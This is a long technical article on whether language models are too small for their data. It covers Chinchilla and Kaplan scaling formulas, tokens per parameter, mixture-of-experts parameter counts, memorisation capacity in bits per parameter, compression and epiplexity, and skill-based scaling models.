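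With the refitted values, doubling GPT-3's data would lower its loss by 0.030 nats, and doubling its parameters would lower it by 0.013. For Llama-3-8B, doubling the data would lower the loss by only 0.007 nats, while doubling the parameters would lower it by 0.037. For each model, doubling either one takes the same amount of computation.

The formula gives the two models nearly the same total loss, about 2.0 nats, although one is 22 times the size of the other. They may still differ in quality in practice, because their training text and tokens differ, both from each other's and from those used to fit the formula.

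The total is also more certain than the individual terms. When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula, GPT-3's data term fell by 0.12 and E rose by about as much, so the total hardly changed. The choice of training runs affects the terms too. If every model in a study has the same number of tokens per parameter, size and data grow together, and the results can't show which of them lowered the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted the formula to two selections of runs on Wikipedia and got a value of A above 4 million from one and 239 from the other.

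Llama-3-8B is also far outside the range that Hoffmann and colleagues studied, with 30 times as much data as their longest runs. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula fits the original runs well but becomes less accurate the further it is extrapolated to larger ones. According to *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), fits made at ordinary ratios of data to parameters overestimate how much extra data helps at very high ratios, which makes Llama-3-8B an even poorer candidate for more data.

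A more basic objection is that the Chinchilla formula adds the effects of too few parameters and too little data, whereas *Skaling* (2026) lets size and data interact. On one collection of runs, the *Skaling* formula had about a third of the Chinchilla formula's error when predicting larger models and less than half when predicting larger datasets, though it did hardly better on the most distant predictions. If size and data interact, the loss doesn't divide neatly into a part caused by each.

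Kaplan and colleagues had already used a formula that combines them:

loss = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

Here N_c, D_c, α_N and α_D are fitted constants. With their fitted values, the two terms inside the brackets are similar for GPT-3, but for Llama-3-8B the size term is hundreds of times larger than the data term. Llama-3-8B is therefore short of parameters under either formula, while whether GPT-3 was short of data depends more on which formula we use.

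### Why developers go past 20 tokens per parameter

The figure of 20 comes from balancing the two terms. With 6ND fixed, making the model 1% larger lowers the size term by about α%, but it also means using 1% less data, which raises the data term by about β%. The loss is lowest when the two effects cancel:

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

The refitted α and β are nearly equal, so the two terms should be too, and for Chinchilla they are. The published values imply about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's budget, so Chinchilla looks short of data in the table's published columns.

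*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives how the best ratio changes with the budget:

D/N = K · C^((α − β)/(α + β))

K is a constant. If α and β were equal, the ratio would not change. Using a thousand times more computation lowers the ratio by about 16% with the refitted values and raises it by about 95% with the published ones.

But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. It doesn't account for the computation needed to use the model afterwards, which is about 2N operations for every token the model reads or writes. A company that expects heavy use can save money by training a smaller model for longer.

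Suppose a developer wants to match Chinchilla's loss with a model half its size. Going from 70 to 35 billion parameters raises the size term in the refitted formula from 0.081 to 0.104. To make up for that, the data term has to fall from 0.075 to 0.053, which takes 3.6 trillion training tokens instead of 1.4 trillion, or 104 tokens per parameter. Training takes 30% more compute, but processing each token afterwards takes half as much. The smaller model therefore uses less compute overall once it has processed about 2.5 trillion tokens in use.

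By this formula, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could not reach Chinchilla's loss however much of the same data it was trained on, because its size term alone exceeds the sum of Chinchilla's two terms.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training tokens per active parameter grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 in models whose parameters anyone can download. (Active parameters are those a model uses for a given token, which in most older models is all of them.) Smaller models have higher ratios because developers often train several sizes on the same text. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of individual models, gives 286 for Llama 2-7B and 29 for Llama 2-70B, both trained on 2 trillion tokens. Llama 3.1-405B, a later model, has only 39.

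By November 2026, Llama-3-8B's ratio of tokens to parameters no longer looked extreme. *K2-Horizon* reports training its 3.7B model on 22 trillion tokens, or about 4,300 per parameter counting embeddings. Other models generated about 10 trillion of the tokens in the corpus, some by rewriting existing text. A rewritten page adds less information than a new page of the same length, so the ratio probably overstates how much there was to learn.

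### Counting parameters in a mixture of experts

Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, and for them the count depends on which parameters we include. An ordinary, dense transformer uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture of experts replaces most feed-forward layers with many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The largest K2-Horizon model has 192 experts in most of its layers and uses eight of them for each token, plus one that is always on. It has 379 billion parameters in total, but only about 24 billion are active for any one token.

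| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 670 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 15.5 | 484 |
| A.X K2 (2026) | 688 billion | 33 billion | 8.2 trillion | 12 | 248 |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B (2026) | 379 billion | 24 billion | 15.1 trillion | 40 | 640 |

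The figures for DeepSeek-V3 come from Epoch AI. Those for Kimi K2 come from *Kimi K2* (2025), by Bai, Bao and colleagues at the Chinese company Moonshot. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model that is unrelated to the other two, despite its name. The token counts cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict general text.

By total parameters, three of these four models are close to or below Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. By active parameters, all four have more than ten times that ratio. In the refitted formula, Kimi K2's data term is 0.03. Its size term is also 0.03 if we count all its parameters, so the model is almost perfectly balanced. If we count only the active ones, the size term is 0.11 and the model is clearly short of parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to dense models, so we can't use it to decide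 which count is right.

The total parameter count seems the right measure of what a model can store, since every expert can hold something that the others don't. The active count determines how much computation goes into each token. *K2-Horizon* gives some evidence that the total matters more for performance. It compares a dense model with 32 billion parameters and a mixture of experts with 36 billion, trained on the same text. The mixture used about a seventh as many parameters per token, but it matched the dense model or came within a few points of it on every benchmark. It isn't a clean test, though, because the mixture also had two improvements to its attention layers that the dense model lacked.

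Even by the highest of these counts, there are at least 12 tokens per parameter. Mixture-of-experts models weaken the claim that today's models are far too small for their data, but they still have fewer parameters than tokens.

### Repeated passes over scarce data

All these figures assume that new text is plentiful. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that the text on the web grows by 3% a year while the computation spent on pre-training grows fourfold. They asked what a developer should do with unlimited computation and a fixed amount of text. To imitate that future on a small scale, they trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens. The largest had seven parameters for every token, 140 times the Chinchilla ratio.

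These models overfitted with standard methods. Going through the text several times helped at first, but too many passes raised the loss on new text. Increasing model size also eventually raised the loss, even when Kim and colleagues chose the best number of passes for each size. The model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss than the one with 600 million.

Much stronger regularisation solved the problem. Language-model developers typically set weight decay, the penalty on large parameters, to 0.1. The best setting here was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2 for the two largest. With the penalty, the learning rate and the number of passes all tuned for each size, the loss fell steadily as the models grew:

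loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions. This agrees with theory for linear regression, in which the right amount of regularisation removes the peak of double descent.

The formula also shows that adding parameters helps little when data is the limit. Growing from 300 million to 1.4 billion parameters lowers the loss by about 0.14 nats, and all further growth could lower it by only about 0.04 more. Llama-3-8B, by contrast, would gain much from more parameters but little from more data.

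Kim and colleagues found it better to use the extra computation to train several models separately and average their predictions. Together, three models of 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than the 3.43 that the researchers predicted for a single model of unlimited size. With further tuning, the loss would approach 3.27 as more models of that size were added. With 200 million tokens, their best combination of methods would reach a loss for which the standard approach would need 5.17 times as much text. They also trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate eight such models, and it kept 83% of the gain. So the eight models had many more parameters than the final predictor needed, but the extra parameters helped to produce it.

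This small experiment used about 75,000 times less text than Llama-3-8B's training did. Kim and colleagues repeated it with more tokens and expect the savings to continue, but nobody has shown this at the scale of today's largest models. Synthetic text, like that in K2-Horizon's training data, also addresses the shortage, but does so by raising the token count.

### Learning in stages

Spare parameters may also help when a model meets different kinds of data one after another. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) study what they call primacy bias, the lasting harm that early training data does to later learning. They trained small image classifiers in two phases. In the first, some networks trained on the real task and others on images with random labels. In the second, which was much longer, both groups trained mainly on the real task. Narrow networks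 that started on random labels never caught up with those that started on the real task, but among wide networks the difference almost disappeared.

The narrow networks had enough parameters to learn the task well when they began with it, but they failed after the first phase because it had already shaped the units they needed. Harwani and Zheng compared the most active units at the end of each phase and found that the overlap was mostly smaller in larger networks, which suggests that these could learn the new task with different units. A network that is large enough to learn a task from scratch can therefore be too small to learn it after a bad first phase of training.

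Their evidence for language models is weaker. They trained models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters on code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of training and mostly on English for the second. At all three sizes, these models ended with a higher loss on English than models that started with English. The models that started with English also saw about twice as much of it, which could explain some of the gap. However, Harwani and Zheng report that each half was largely long enough for training to converge. They gave the larger models more data so that all three sizes stayed under-parameterised. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether an over-parameterised language model would avoid the problem.

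They propose a remedy that adds no parameters, which is to use some of the updates throughout training on data that would otherwise come later. In the billion-parameter models, replacing 30% of the updates in this way reduced the harm to English and lowered the average loss over both kinds of text.

### Fine-tuning has far less data

After pre-training, developers train models in shorter stages on more selective data, with far fewer tokens per parameter. The largest K2-Horizon model, which has 379 billion parameters, was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens (about 40 per parameter). It then had about 1.9 trillion tokens in a middle stage (about 5 per parameter) and 330 billion in a later stage of fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour (about 0.9 per parameter). By this count, the fine-tuning stage had more parameters than data.

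Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) measured how many adjustable parameters fine-tuning actually needs. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves each original matrix W unchanged and adds a small correction to it:

W′ = W + γBA

B and A are thin matrices and γ is a constant. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries. At rank 1, the smallest version, B is a single column and A is a single row, so together they have only 8,192 entries. Each additional rank adds a column to B and a row to A. The AI company Thinking Machines tried ranks from 1 to 512, choosing a learning rate separately for each, and compared the results with those from adjusting every parameter in the model.

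On small and medium-sized sets of example answers, LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning if the rank was high enough. Low-rank versions followed the same learning curve at first, but then their loss fell more slowly. The lower the rank, the sooner this happened. Thinking Machines interprets the start of this slowdown as the point when the adjustable parameters run out of capacity.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem and gets a reward if its answer is correct, needed even fewer adjustable parameters. On mathematics problems, rank 1, the smallest version of LoRA, matched full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B with about 3 million parameters instead of 8 billion. The company's explanation is that a reward for a right or wrong answer carries at most one bit, however long the answer is. About 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each therefore supply at most 320,000 bits, and rank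 1 has nearly ten times that many parameters.

LoRA's performance depended on where the adjustable parameters were as well as how many there were. With about 250 million in each case, it worked better in the feed-forward layers than in the attention layers, which move information between tokens.

These results concern the size of the change that fine-tuning makes. They don't imply that a model with 3 million parameters could solve the same problems, because the fine-tuned model still relies mostly on the other 8 billion. Llama-3.1-8B has thousands of times more parameters than this training needed to adjust, but it could still be too small for its pretraining text.

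## How much information can a network store?

Developers usually store each parameter as a 16-bit or 32-bit number, but most experiments find that a trained transformer holds only about 2 to 4 bits of information about its data per parameter. At that rate, most of today's language models can store only a small fraction of their training text.

### Measuring storage with random data

Storage is hard to measure because a model can predict text without having stored it. For example, it can complete "the capital of France is" correctly without having memorised any particular page. In *How much can language models memorize?* (first released in May 2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues avoid this problem by training models on sequences of random tokens. A model can predict these sequences, like random labels, only by memorising them.

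If a model gives the correct token probability p, the amount it has stored about that token is the difference between the loss from blind guessing, log₂V bits for a vocabulary of V tokens, and its own loss, −log₂p. The sum over all the data is the total memorisation:

M = Σ (log₂V + log₂p)

With a vocabulary of 2,048, each random token carries 11 bits. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one half has stored 10 of those bits, and a model that guesses uniformly has stored none.

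A model can memorise a small random dataset completely, so M at first grows with the amount of data. It then levels off at the model's storage capacity. Morris and colleagues found that this capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits each. At that rate, the smallest GPT-2 can store about 450 million bits, or 56 megabytes, while its parameters take up half a gigabyte.

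### What happens when real text exceeds the capacity

Real text has patterns, so Morris and colleagues divided the information a model stores about it into two parts. Generalisation is information about the process that produces the text, such as grammar and common facts. Unintended memorisation is information about the particular sample the model trained on. They estimated unintended memorisation by comparing the model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language. If a passage has a total loss of 100 bits under the reference model and 70 under the trained model, the trained model has memorised about 30 bits of it.

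As Morris and colleagues trained models on more text, unintended memorisation grew until it filled the models' capacity, then declined as the models began to generalise. Test loss showed double descent, with the second descent starting at about the point where the data contained more information than the models could store. This gives the interpolation threshold in bits instead of parameters per example. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store every example separately has to share information between examples, which means learning what they have in common.

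A model can generalise before it runs out of room, though. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number. Large models roughly showed the pattern known as grokking, in which a model fits its training examples long before it gets new ones right. But many smaller models generalised straight away, despite having well over the capacity needed to memorise the examples.

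Song and Ye explain this as a race between learning the general rule and memorising the data. They measured how long each model took to learn division and how long it took to memorise the same amount of random data. Across ten primes, the model size at which memorising became faster closely tracked the size at which grokking began (rank correlation 0.988), although it was typically about 48% too high. So limited capacity can push a model towards general rules, but a model with spare capacity may still learn them before it memorises the data if they are easy enough.

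### Storing facts instead of sequences

Verbatim text is a poor measure of useful knowledge because the same fact can be worded in many ways. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, counted only the facts. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun, which together carry 47.6 bits per person. They wrote each person's biography from randomly chosen sentence templates, so the models were trained on many wordings of each fact.

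Names carry information too. With 160 million possible names, a list of one million people adds about 7.3 bits per person, bringing the whole dataset to about 55 million bits. A model that stores 2 bits per parameter needs about 27 million parameters to learn it.

After 1,000 exposures to each fact, models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters reached a peak of at least 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Depth and width made little difference. After 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter. The models could also use most of what they had stored. After fine-tuning on questions about half the people, they could answer questions about the other half.

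Allen-Zhu and Li trained these models with 16-bit numbers. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits afterwards barely reduced the models' capacity, while rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, more than Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate for English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. But most training text is not encyclopedic, and the other text can reduce how much useful knowledge a model stores. In one of their experiments, a model saw each useful biography 100 times, but seven-eighths of its training tokens described 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for it to learn about. Its capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful biographies with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of two.

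The biography experiments also help settle whether to count all the parameters in a mixture of experts or only those active for each token. A model with 32 experts per layer used only 8.8% of its parameters for any one token, but its capacity per *total* parameter was only 1.3 times lower than a dense model's. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, also found the total count more informative when testing real models on about 1,300 factual questions of increasing obscurity. Among mixtures of experts, the total count explained 67% of the variation in scores, and the active count explained 41%.

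Li's scores for 93 dense and mixture models rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, and newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. This suggests better training methods haven't made fact storage much more compact. The correlation is probably somewhat inflated, because Li discarded questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong.

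### Does capacity grow faster than the number of parameters?

In October 2026, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, reported a result that seems to contradict any fixed number of bits per parameter. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France), with three relations and a separate token for every entity. For each number of facts, N, they looked for the smallest dimension d, the length of the residual stream, at which a model could recall every fact. They allowed up to 40,000 exposures and tuned the training settings separately for each dataset. The best fit was

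d = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

So the dimension grows only logarithmically. Going from 45 facts to 49,920 raised it from about 3 to 19.

This happens because the embedding table has a row of d numbers for every token. A dataset with more facts has more entities, and each new entity adds a row.

| Facts | Smallest dimension | Parameters in the table | All other parameters | Bits per parameter, counting all |
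|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 60 | 180 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 2,400 | 1,100 | 1.80 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 30,000 | 2,700 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 316,000 | 4,600 | 2.18 |

For the largest dataset, the table holds 99% of the parameters. If the other 4,600 stored all the facts, each would have to hold about 152 bits, more than a 32-bit number can. When Basareh and colleagues counted every parameter, capacity levelled off between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

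The algebra also implies that the ratio stays bounded. With three facts per entity, the table has about (N/3)·d parameters, and the facts contain N log₂(N/3) bits. Since d grows like log N, both quantities grow like N log N. If the logarithmic fit held indefinitely, their ratio would slowly decline to about 1.6.

In another experiment, Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 but varied the number of entities. With 9,216 entities and one relation, a dimension of 6 was enough. With 144 entities and 64 relations, the table was much smaller and the model needed a dimension of about 46. Counting all the parameters, the two models stored roughly 2.2 and 1.8 bits per parameter, so shrinking the table mostly moved the storage to other parameters.

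A counting argument shows why capacity can't outgrow the parameters for ever. If each of P parameters has b bits, there are at most 2^(bP) different models. N facts with n possible answers each can form n^N different datasets, and a model that has memorised one of them can't also be right about another. Therefore

P ≥ N log₂n / b

*Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) proves a bound of this kind for transformers with fixed precision. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, prove that roughly √N parameters can be enough to memorise N sequences. The two results are consistent because √N parameters can hold N bits only if each has about √N bits of precision, and the precision of real parameters doesn't increase with the size of the dataset.

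Basareh and colleagues conclude that language models may be able to store substantially more than earlier estimates suggest. Their figure of about 2 bits gives little support for that, because an ordinary language model has a fixed vocabulary and doesn't gain a new row of parameters for each new person in its training data.

### Why the estimates differ

| Study | What the model had to store | Bits per parameter |
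|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | random token sequences | 3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | facts in varied sentences | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | facts in varied sentences | 1 |
| Basareh and colleagues, larger datasets | random facts, all recalled | 2.04–2.19 |
| Song and Ye | random labels | 0.785 |

Training time explains some of the spread. Song and Ye found that the time needed to memorise random data grew exponentially with the share of the model's capacity the data would fill. By their fit, filling a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 passes through the data, and filling half takes about 3,100. An experiment that stops too early will therefore underestimate capacity, probably by more for larger datasets. Limited tuning can also lead to underestimates. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and the batch size, the dimension they needed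 grew roughly as N^0.75 instead of logarithmically.

The studies also differ in what they count as stored information. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had to learn how the sentences work, but only the facts counted towards the total. That can't explain the whole gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter, because the models of Basareh and colleagues had no sentences to learn and still stored only about 2. Song and Ye got 0.785 with a method adapted from the one that gave 3.6, using two-layer models that learned one label per example. It is therefore safer to treat 3.6 as the result for one kind of model and data than as a value that holds for all networks.

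### How this compares with the training text

To reproduce a text exactly, a language model must store the information that general patterns can't predict, which is roughly its loss on new text. If we take that loss to be 2 nats (2.9 bits) per token, close to the scaling-law estimate for both GPT-3 and Llama-3-8B, then Llama-3-8B's 15 trillion training tokens contain about 43 trillion bits of such information. At 3.6 bits each, the model's 8 billion parameters can store 29 billion bits, so the text contains about 1,500 times as much as the model can store.

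| Model | Information in the training text | Multiple of storage at 3.6 bits per parameter | Multiple at 2 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.87 trillion bits | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla | 4.0 trillion bits | 16 | 29 |
| Kimi K2 (all parameters) | 45 trillion bits | 12 | 22 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43 trillion bits | 1,500 | 2,700 |

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network can store about 1.25 tokens of text per parameter. The conclusion for Llama-3-8B doesn't depend on the exact figures, since even at 32 bits per parameter, its training text would contain about 170 times as much information as it could store. GPT-3 is close enough to the limit that duplicated text or a slightly different capacity could change whether its training text fits. It probably stored much less than its capacity, however, because its training run was far too short to repeat most passages hundreds of times.

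So Llama-3-8B can't store all its training text word for word, although it can memorise some passages. It may still be large enough for its task of predicting new text, because much of what it can't store doesn't help with that, such as which of two equally good words a writer happened to choose. Similarly, the two coefficients of a line can't reproduce the noise in a thousand points scattered around it, but predicting the next point doesn't require that.

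### Is a model that forgets full?

Models often lose some of their earlier abilities when developers fine-tune them on new material. This may be because the models have no spare capacity, so new information must overwrite the old. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forgetting in Language Models* by adding a penalty for changing the model's predictions on text it had generated before fine-tuning. The penalty specifies what to preserve but adds no capacity.

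In most of their experiments, forgetting almost disappeared. They trained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of general text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning damaged its predictions on general text, and the penalty prevented nearly all of the damage. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which adjusts far fewer parameters, taught the model less mathematics and caused more forgetting. A higher learning rate during fine-tuning also caused more forgetting in models that had started out equally good. So forgetting by itself is weak evidence that a model is full.

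Forgetting that persists despite the penalty is better evidence. Marek and colleagues took two models with 6 million parameters, one trained on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, and fine-tuned both on Spanish. The first improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the second got worse at English whenever it improved at Spanish, regardless of the penalty's strength. Among models with the same loss before fine-tuning, the larger ones forgot less.

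By the same calculation as for Chinchilla, the model with spare capacity had already been trained on about 16 times as much information as it could store. The ratio of data to storage capacity therefore doesn't show whether a model can still learn. That seems to depend on how much of its capacity training has already used effectively, and long training uses more of it. Marek and colleagues inferred this from model size and loss, without measuring the stored bits, and most of their models had at most 46 million parameters.

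Small models can also forget a task during pre-training if it comes up too rarely. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained networks of different widths on a mixture of 32 simple tasks. Even the small networks could have learned any one of these tasks on its own. The researchers repeatedly withheld a rare task, then supplied the missed examples in one batch. The small networks learned some of the task from each batch, but updates from common tasks erased it before the next one. Wider networks kept enough of what they had learned to build on it with the next batch.

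Huang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on ordinary web text with artificial tasks added. Only the larger models learned the rarest tasks. The smaller models lack the capacity for the whole mixture but have enough for the task they keep losing, so showing them that task more often may work better than adding parameters.

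## How complex is the task, and can any model be large enough?

A model is large enough for its task if it can hold everything that helps to predict new data. To judge that, we need a measure of how much there is to learn. The amount of information in the data is not a suitable measure.

### Why entropy is the wrong measure

The entropy of a source, which is the lowest average loss any predictor could reach on it, doesn't measure how difficult the source is to learn. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per flip, the maximum for two outcomes, yet there is nothing to learn about it except the probability of one half. A model with no adjustable parameters can make the best possible predictions, so adding a billion parameters wouldn't improve them. The sequence 010101… has almost no entropy and is also very easy to learn. Difficult tasks lie somewhere between these two examples.

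Random data takes a lot of storage, but a model that only has to predict new data doesn't need to store it. The same applies to the random part of ordinary text, such as the roughly 43 trillion unpredictable bits in Llama-3-8B's training text. We need to separate these bits from the ones that describe the text's patterns.

### Prediction as compression

We can do this with data compression, because any model that predicts the next token can also compress text. In arithmetic coding, we start with the interval from 0 to 1 and give each possible next token a share equal to its predicted probability. We keep the share of the token that actually came next, and repeat the process within that share for each following token. A token with a predicted probability of 1/8, for example, cuts the interval to an eighth of its width. The final width w is the product of the predicted probabilities of the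 tokens that occurred, and specifying a number inside the interval takes about −log₂w bits. The length of the compressed text is therefore within a bit or two of the sum of the model's losses, measured in bits. Anyone with the same model can recover the text from the number.

The recipient does need the model, however. A two-part code includes it:

total length = bits to describe the model + bits to describe the data given the model

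A larger model is worth using only if it saves more bits in encoding the data than it adds to the description of the model, which never happens when the data are coin flips.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) measured both parts in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. They compressed the first billion bytes of a copy of English Wikipedia and counted two bytes for each parameter. The percentages are the compressed size divided by the original size.

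| Compressor | Text alone | Text and model |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion | 11.3% | 211.3% |
| Chinchilla, 7 billion | 10.2% | 1,410.2% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |

The largest model compresses the text best, but it takes up 140 gigabytes itself, and the text is only one gigabyte. The tiny transformer has the lowest total size, counting both the model and the compressed text. The 70-billion-parameter model saves 19 megabytes more per gigabyte of text than the 7-billion-parameter one but is 126 gigabytes larger, so its total would be the lower of the two only beyond about 6.6 terabytes of text. At four bytes per token, that is 1.7 trillion tokens, close to the 1.4 trillion that DeepMind trained it on.

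This calculation is only rough. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so it may have memorised some of the test text, and two bytes per parameter is far more than a model's parameters seem to hold. But when Delétang and colleagues trained small transformers themselves, they also found that the best model size rose with the amount of text. By this measure, a model can be too large for its data and still too small for the task, like the degree-9 polynomial fitted to five points from a degree-30 curve.

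### The structure that a limited observer can extract

The split a two-part code makes between structure and noise depends on which models we allow. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator looks like coin flips, although a short program produces it from a short secret seed. Someone with unlimited time could try every seed and then predict the output perfectly, but anyone else has to treat it as noise.

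In January 2026, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a measure that takes this into account. Among all the programs P that run within a time limit T, they choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the expected length of the data X when encoded with its predictions. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity of the data, meaning the structure that an observer with that much computation can extract. The second term is the part that still looks random. Coin flips have an epiplexity close to zero, because the program for guessing evenly is tiny. Finzi and colleagues prove that the same holds for pseudorandom numbers if the observer's computing time is limited to a polynomial in the length of the data.

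Finzi and colleagues illustrate the measure with cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a rule updates each cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained transformers to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. With rule 15, which produces repeating patterns, the models soon predicted as well as possible and had learned very little. With rule 30 they made no progress, because they couldn't distinguish the result from randomness. With rule 54 the loss kept falling with more computation, and the models learned a lot of structure. All three rules can be specified in just eight bits, since there are only 256 possible rules, so the simplicity of the process that generates the data doesn't determine how large a model must be.

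In another experiment with rule 54, some models could work through the intermediate steps, and others had to predict the final row directly. The models that predicted directly had to learn more and more about the patterns that travel along the row and what happens when they collide. Above a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step models became the better choice and the epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because these models had learned the eight-bit rule itself. A model that can compute for longer may therefore need fewer parameters for the same task. In principle, a short program that simulated physics might predict human writing, but it would need too much computation to run.

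For natural data, Finzi and colleagues found the most structure in web text, less in chess games and the least in small photographs. The photographs contained the most information overall, but more than 99% of it was random. The researchers warn that epiplexity measures how much a model learns and doesn't guarantee that what it learns will be useful for any particular purpose.

We can use their method to estimate the structure in Llama-3-8B's training text. A model takes in information for as long as its loss is falling, so the area between the loss curve and the final loss is a rough measure of what it has learned. For a model so large that only the data term in Chinchilla's formula matters, this area is

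∫₀ᴰ (B/t^β − B/D^β) dt = [β/(1 − β)] · B · D^(1−β)

With the refitted constants and 15 trillion tokens, it comes to about 390 billion bits. That is less than 1% of the 43 trillion unpredictable bits in the same text, but more than 13 times what Llama-3-8B can store at 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model would need about 110 billion parameters to hold it all.

The estimate could easily be several times too high. Finzi and colleagues report that the area method typically gives a figure several times higher than a more rigorous method does, and 15 trillion tokens is far beyond the range of the original fit. But even a fifth of 390 billion bits would be more than twice Llama-3-8B's capacity. In the formula, the extractable structure also grows without limit, by about 55% each time the text doubles, so no fixed number of bits would be enough for a model to learn the whole of language.

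### A long tail of skills

One reason for this could be that language draws on an enormous number of skills and facts, most of them rarely needed. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that these come in separate units that a model either has or hasn't learned. A model learns the most frequently used units first, and the frequencies follow a power law:

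p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here k is a skill's rank and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the frequencies add up to 1. Suppose the loss is a on text where the model has the skill it needs, and b where it doesn't. After the model has learned the n commonest skills,

loss = a + (b − a) · (p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …)

For large n, an integral approximates the sum over the unlearned skills:

Σ_{k>n} k^−(α+1) ≈ ∫ₙ^∞ k^−(α+1) dk = n^−α / α

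The reducible loss, the part above a, is therefore proportional to n^−α. If each skill takes C parameters, a model with N parameters can hold N/C of them, so the reducible loss falls as N^−α, like the size term in Chinchilla's formula.

Chinchilla's exponent for model size is about 0.34. Since 2^−0.34 is 0.79, learning twice as many skills removes about a fifth of the reducible loss. Halving that loss takes 7.7 times as many skills, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 870 times as many. With this exponent, the thousand most common skills cover 92% of uses and the million most common cover 99.2%, but no finite number covers everything. On this account, no model is large enough to cover all of language, although the shortfall can become very small.

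Michaud and colleagues showed that the mechanism works on an artificial task made of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to work out whether the sum of three particular bits, out of 100, was odd or even. Larger networks learned more of the subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. Each subtask went from unlearned to learned quite suddenly at a certain network size, but the average loss across subtasks fell smoothly as networks grew.

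Michaud and colleagues have much weaker evidence for real language. In the Pythia models, which have 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting embeddings), the loss on most tokens fell gradually over several sizes, so each of these tokens would have to depend on many skills. To estimate how often models use different skills, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped them by the parameter changes that would improve each prediction. The size of the groups fell with rank to the power −1.24. They had expected −1.08, based on a scaling exponent of 0.083 for the Pythia models, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. A scaling exponent of 0.34 would imply −1.34, which fits just as well. They also acknowledge that a smooth process might explain the scaling of language models more simply than separate skills do.

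### When skills conflict

In the quantization model, a missing skill affects only the text that needs it. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) study skills that compete for the same parameters. In one of their models, each skill is a direction in parameter space, and the skill level is how far training has moved the parameters in that direction. They call a network under-parameterised if it has more skills to learn than its parameter space has dimensions. The skill directions then can't all be perpendicular, so improving one skill changes others. They conjecture that today's language models are under-parameterised in this sense.

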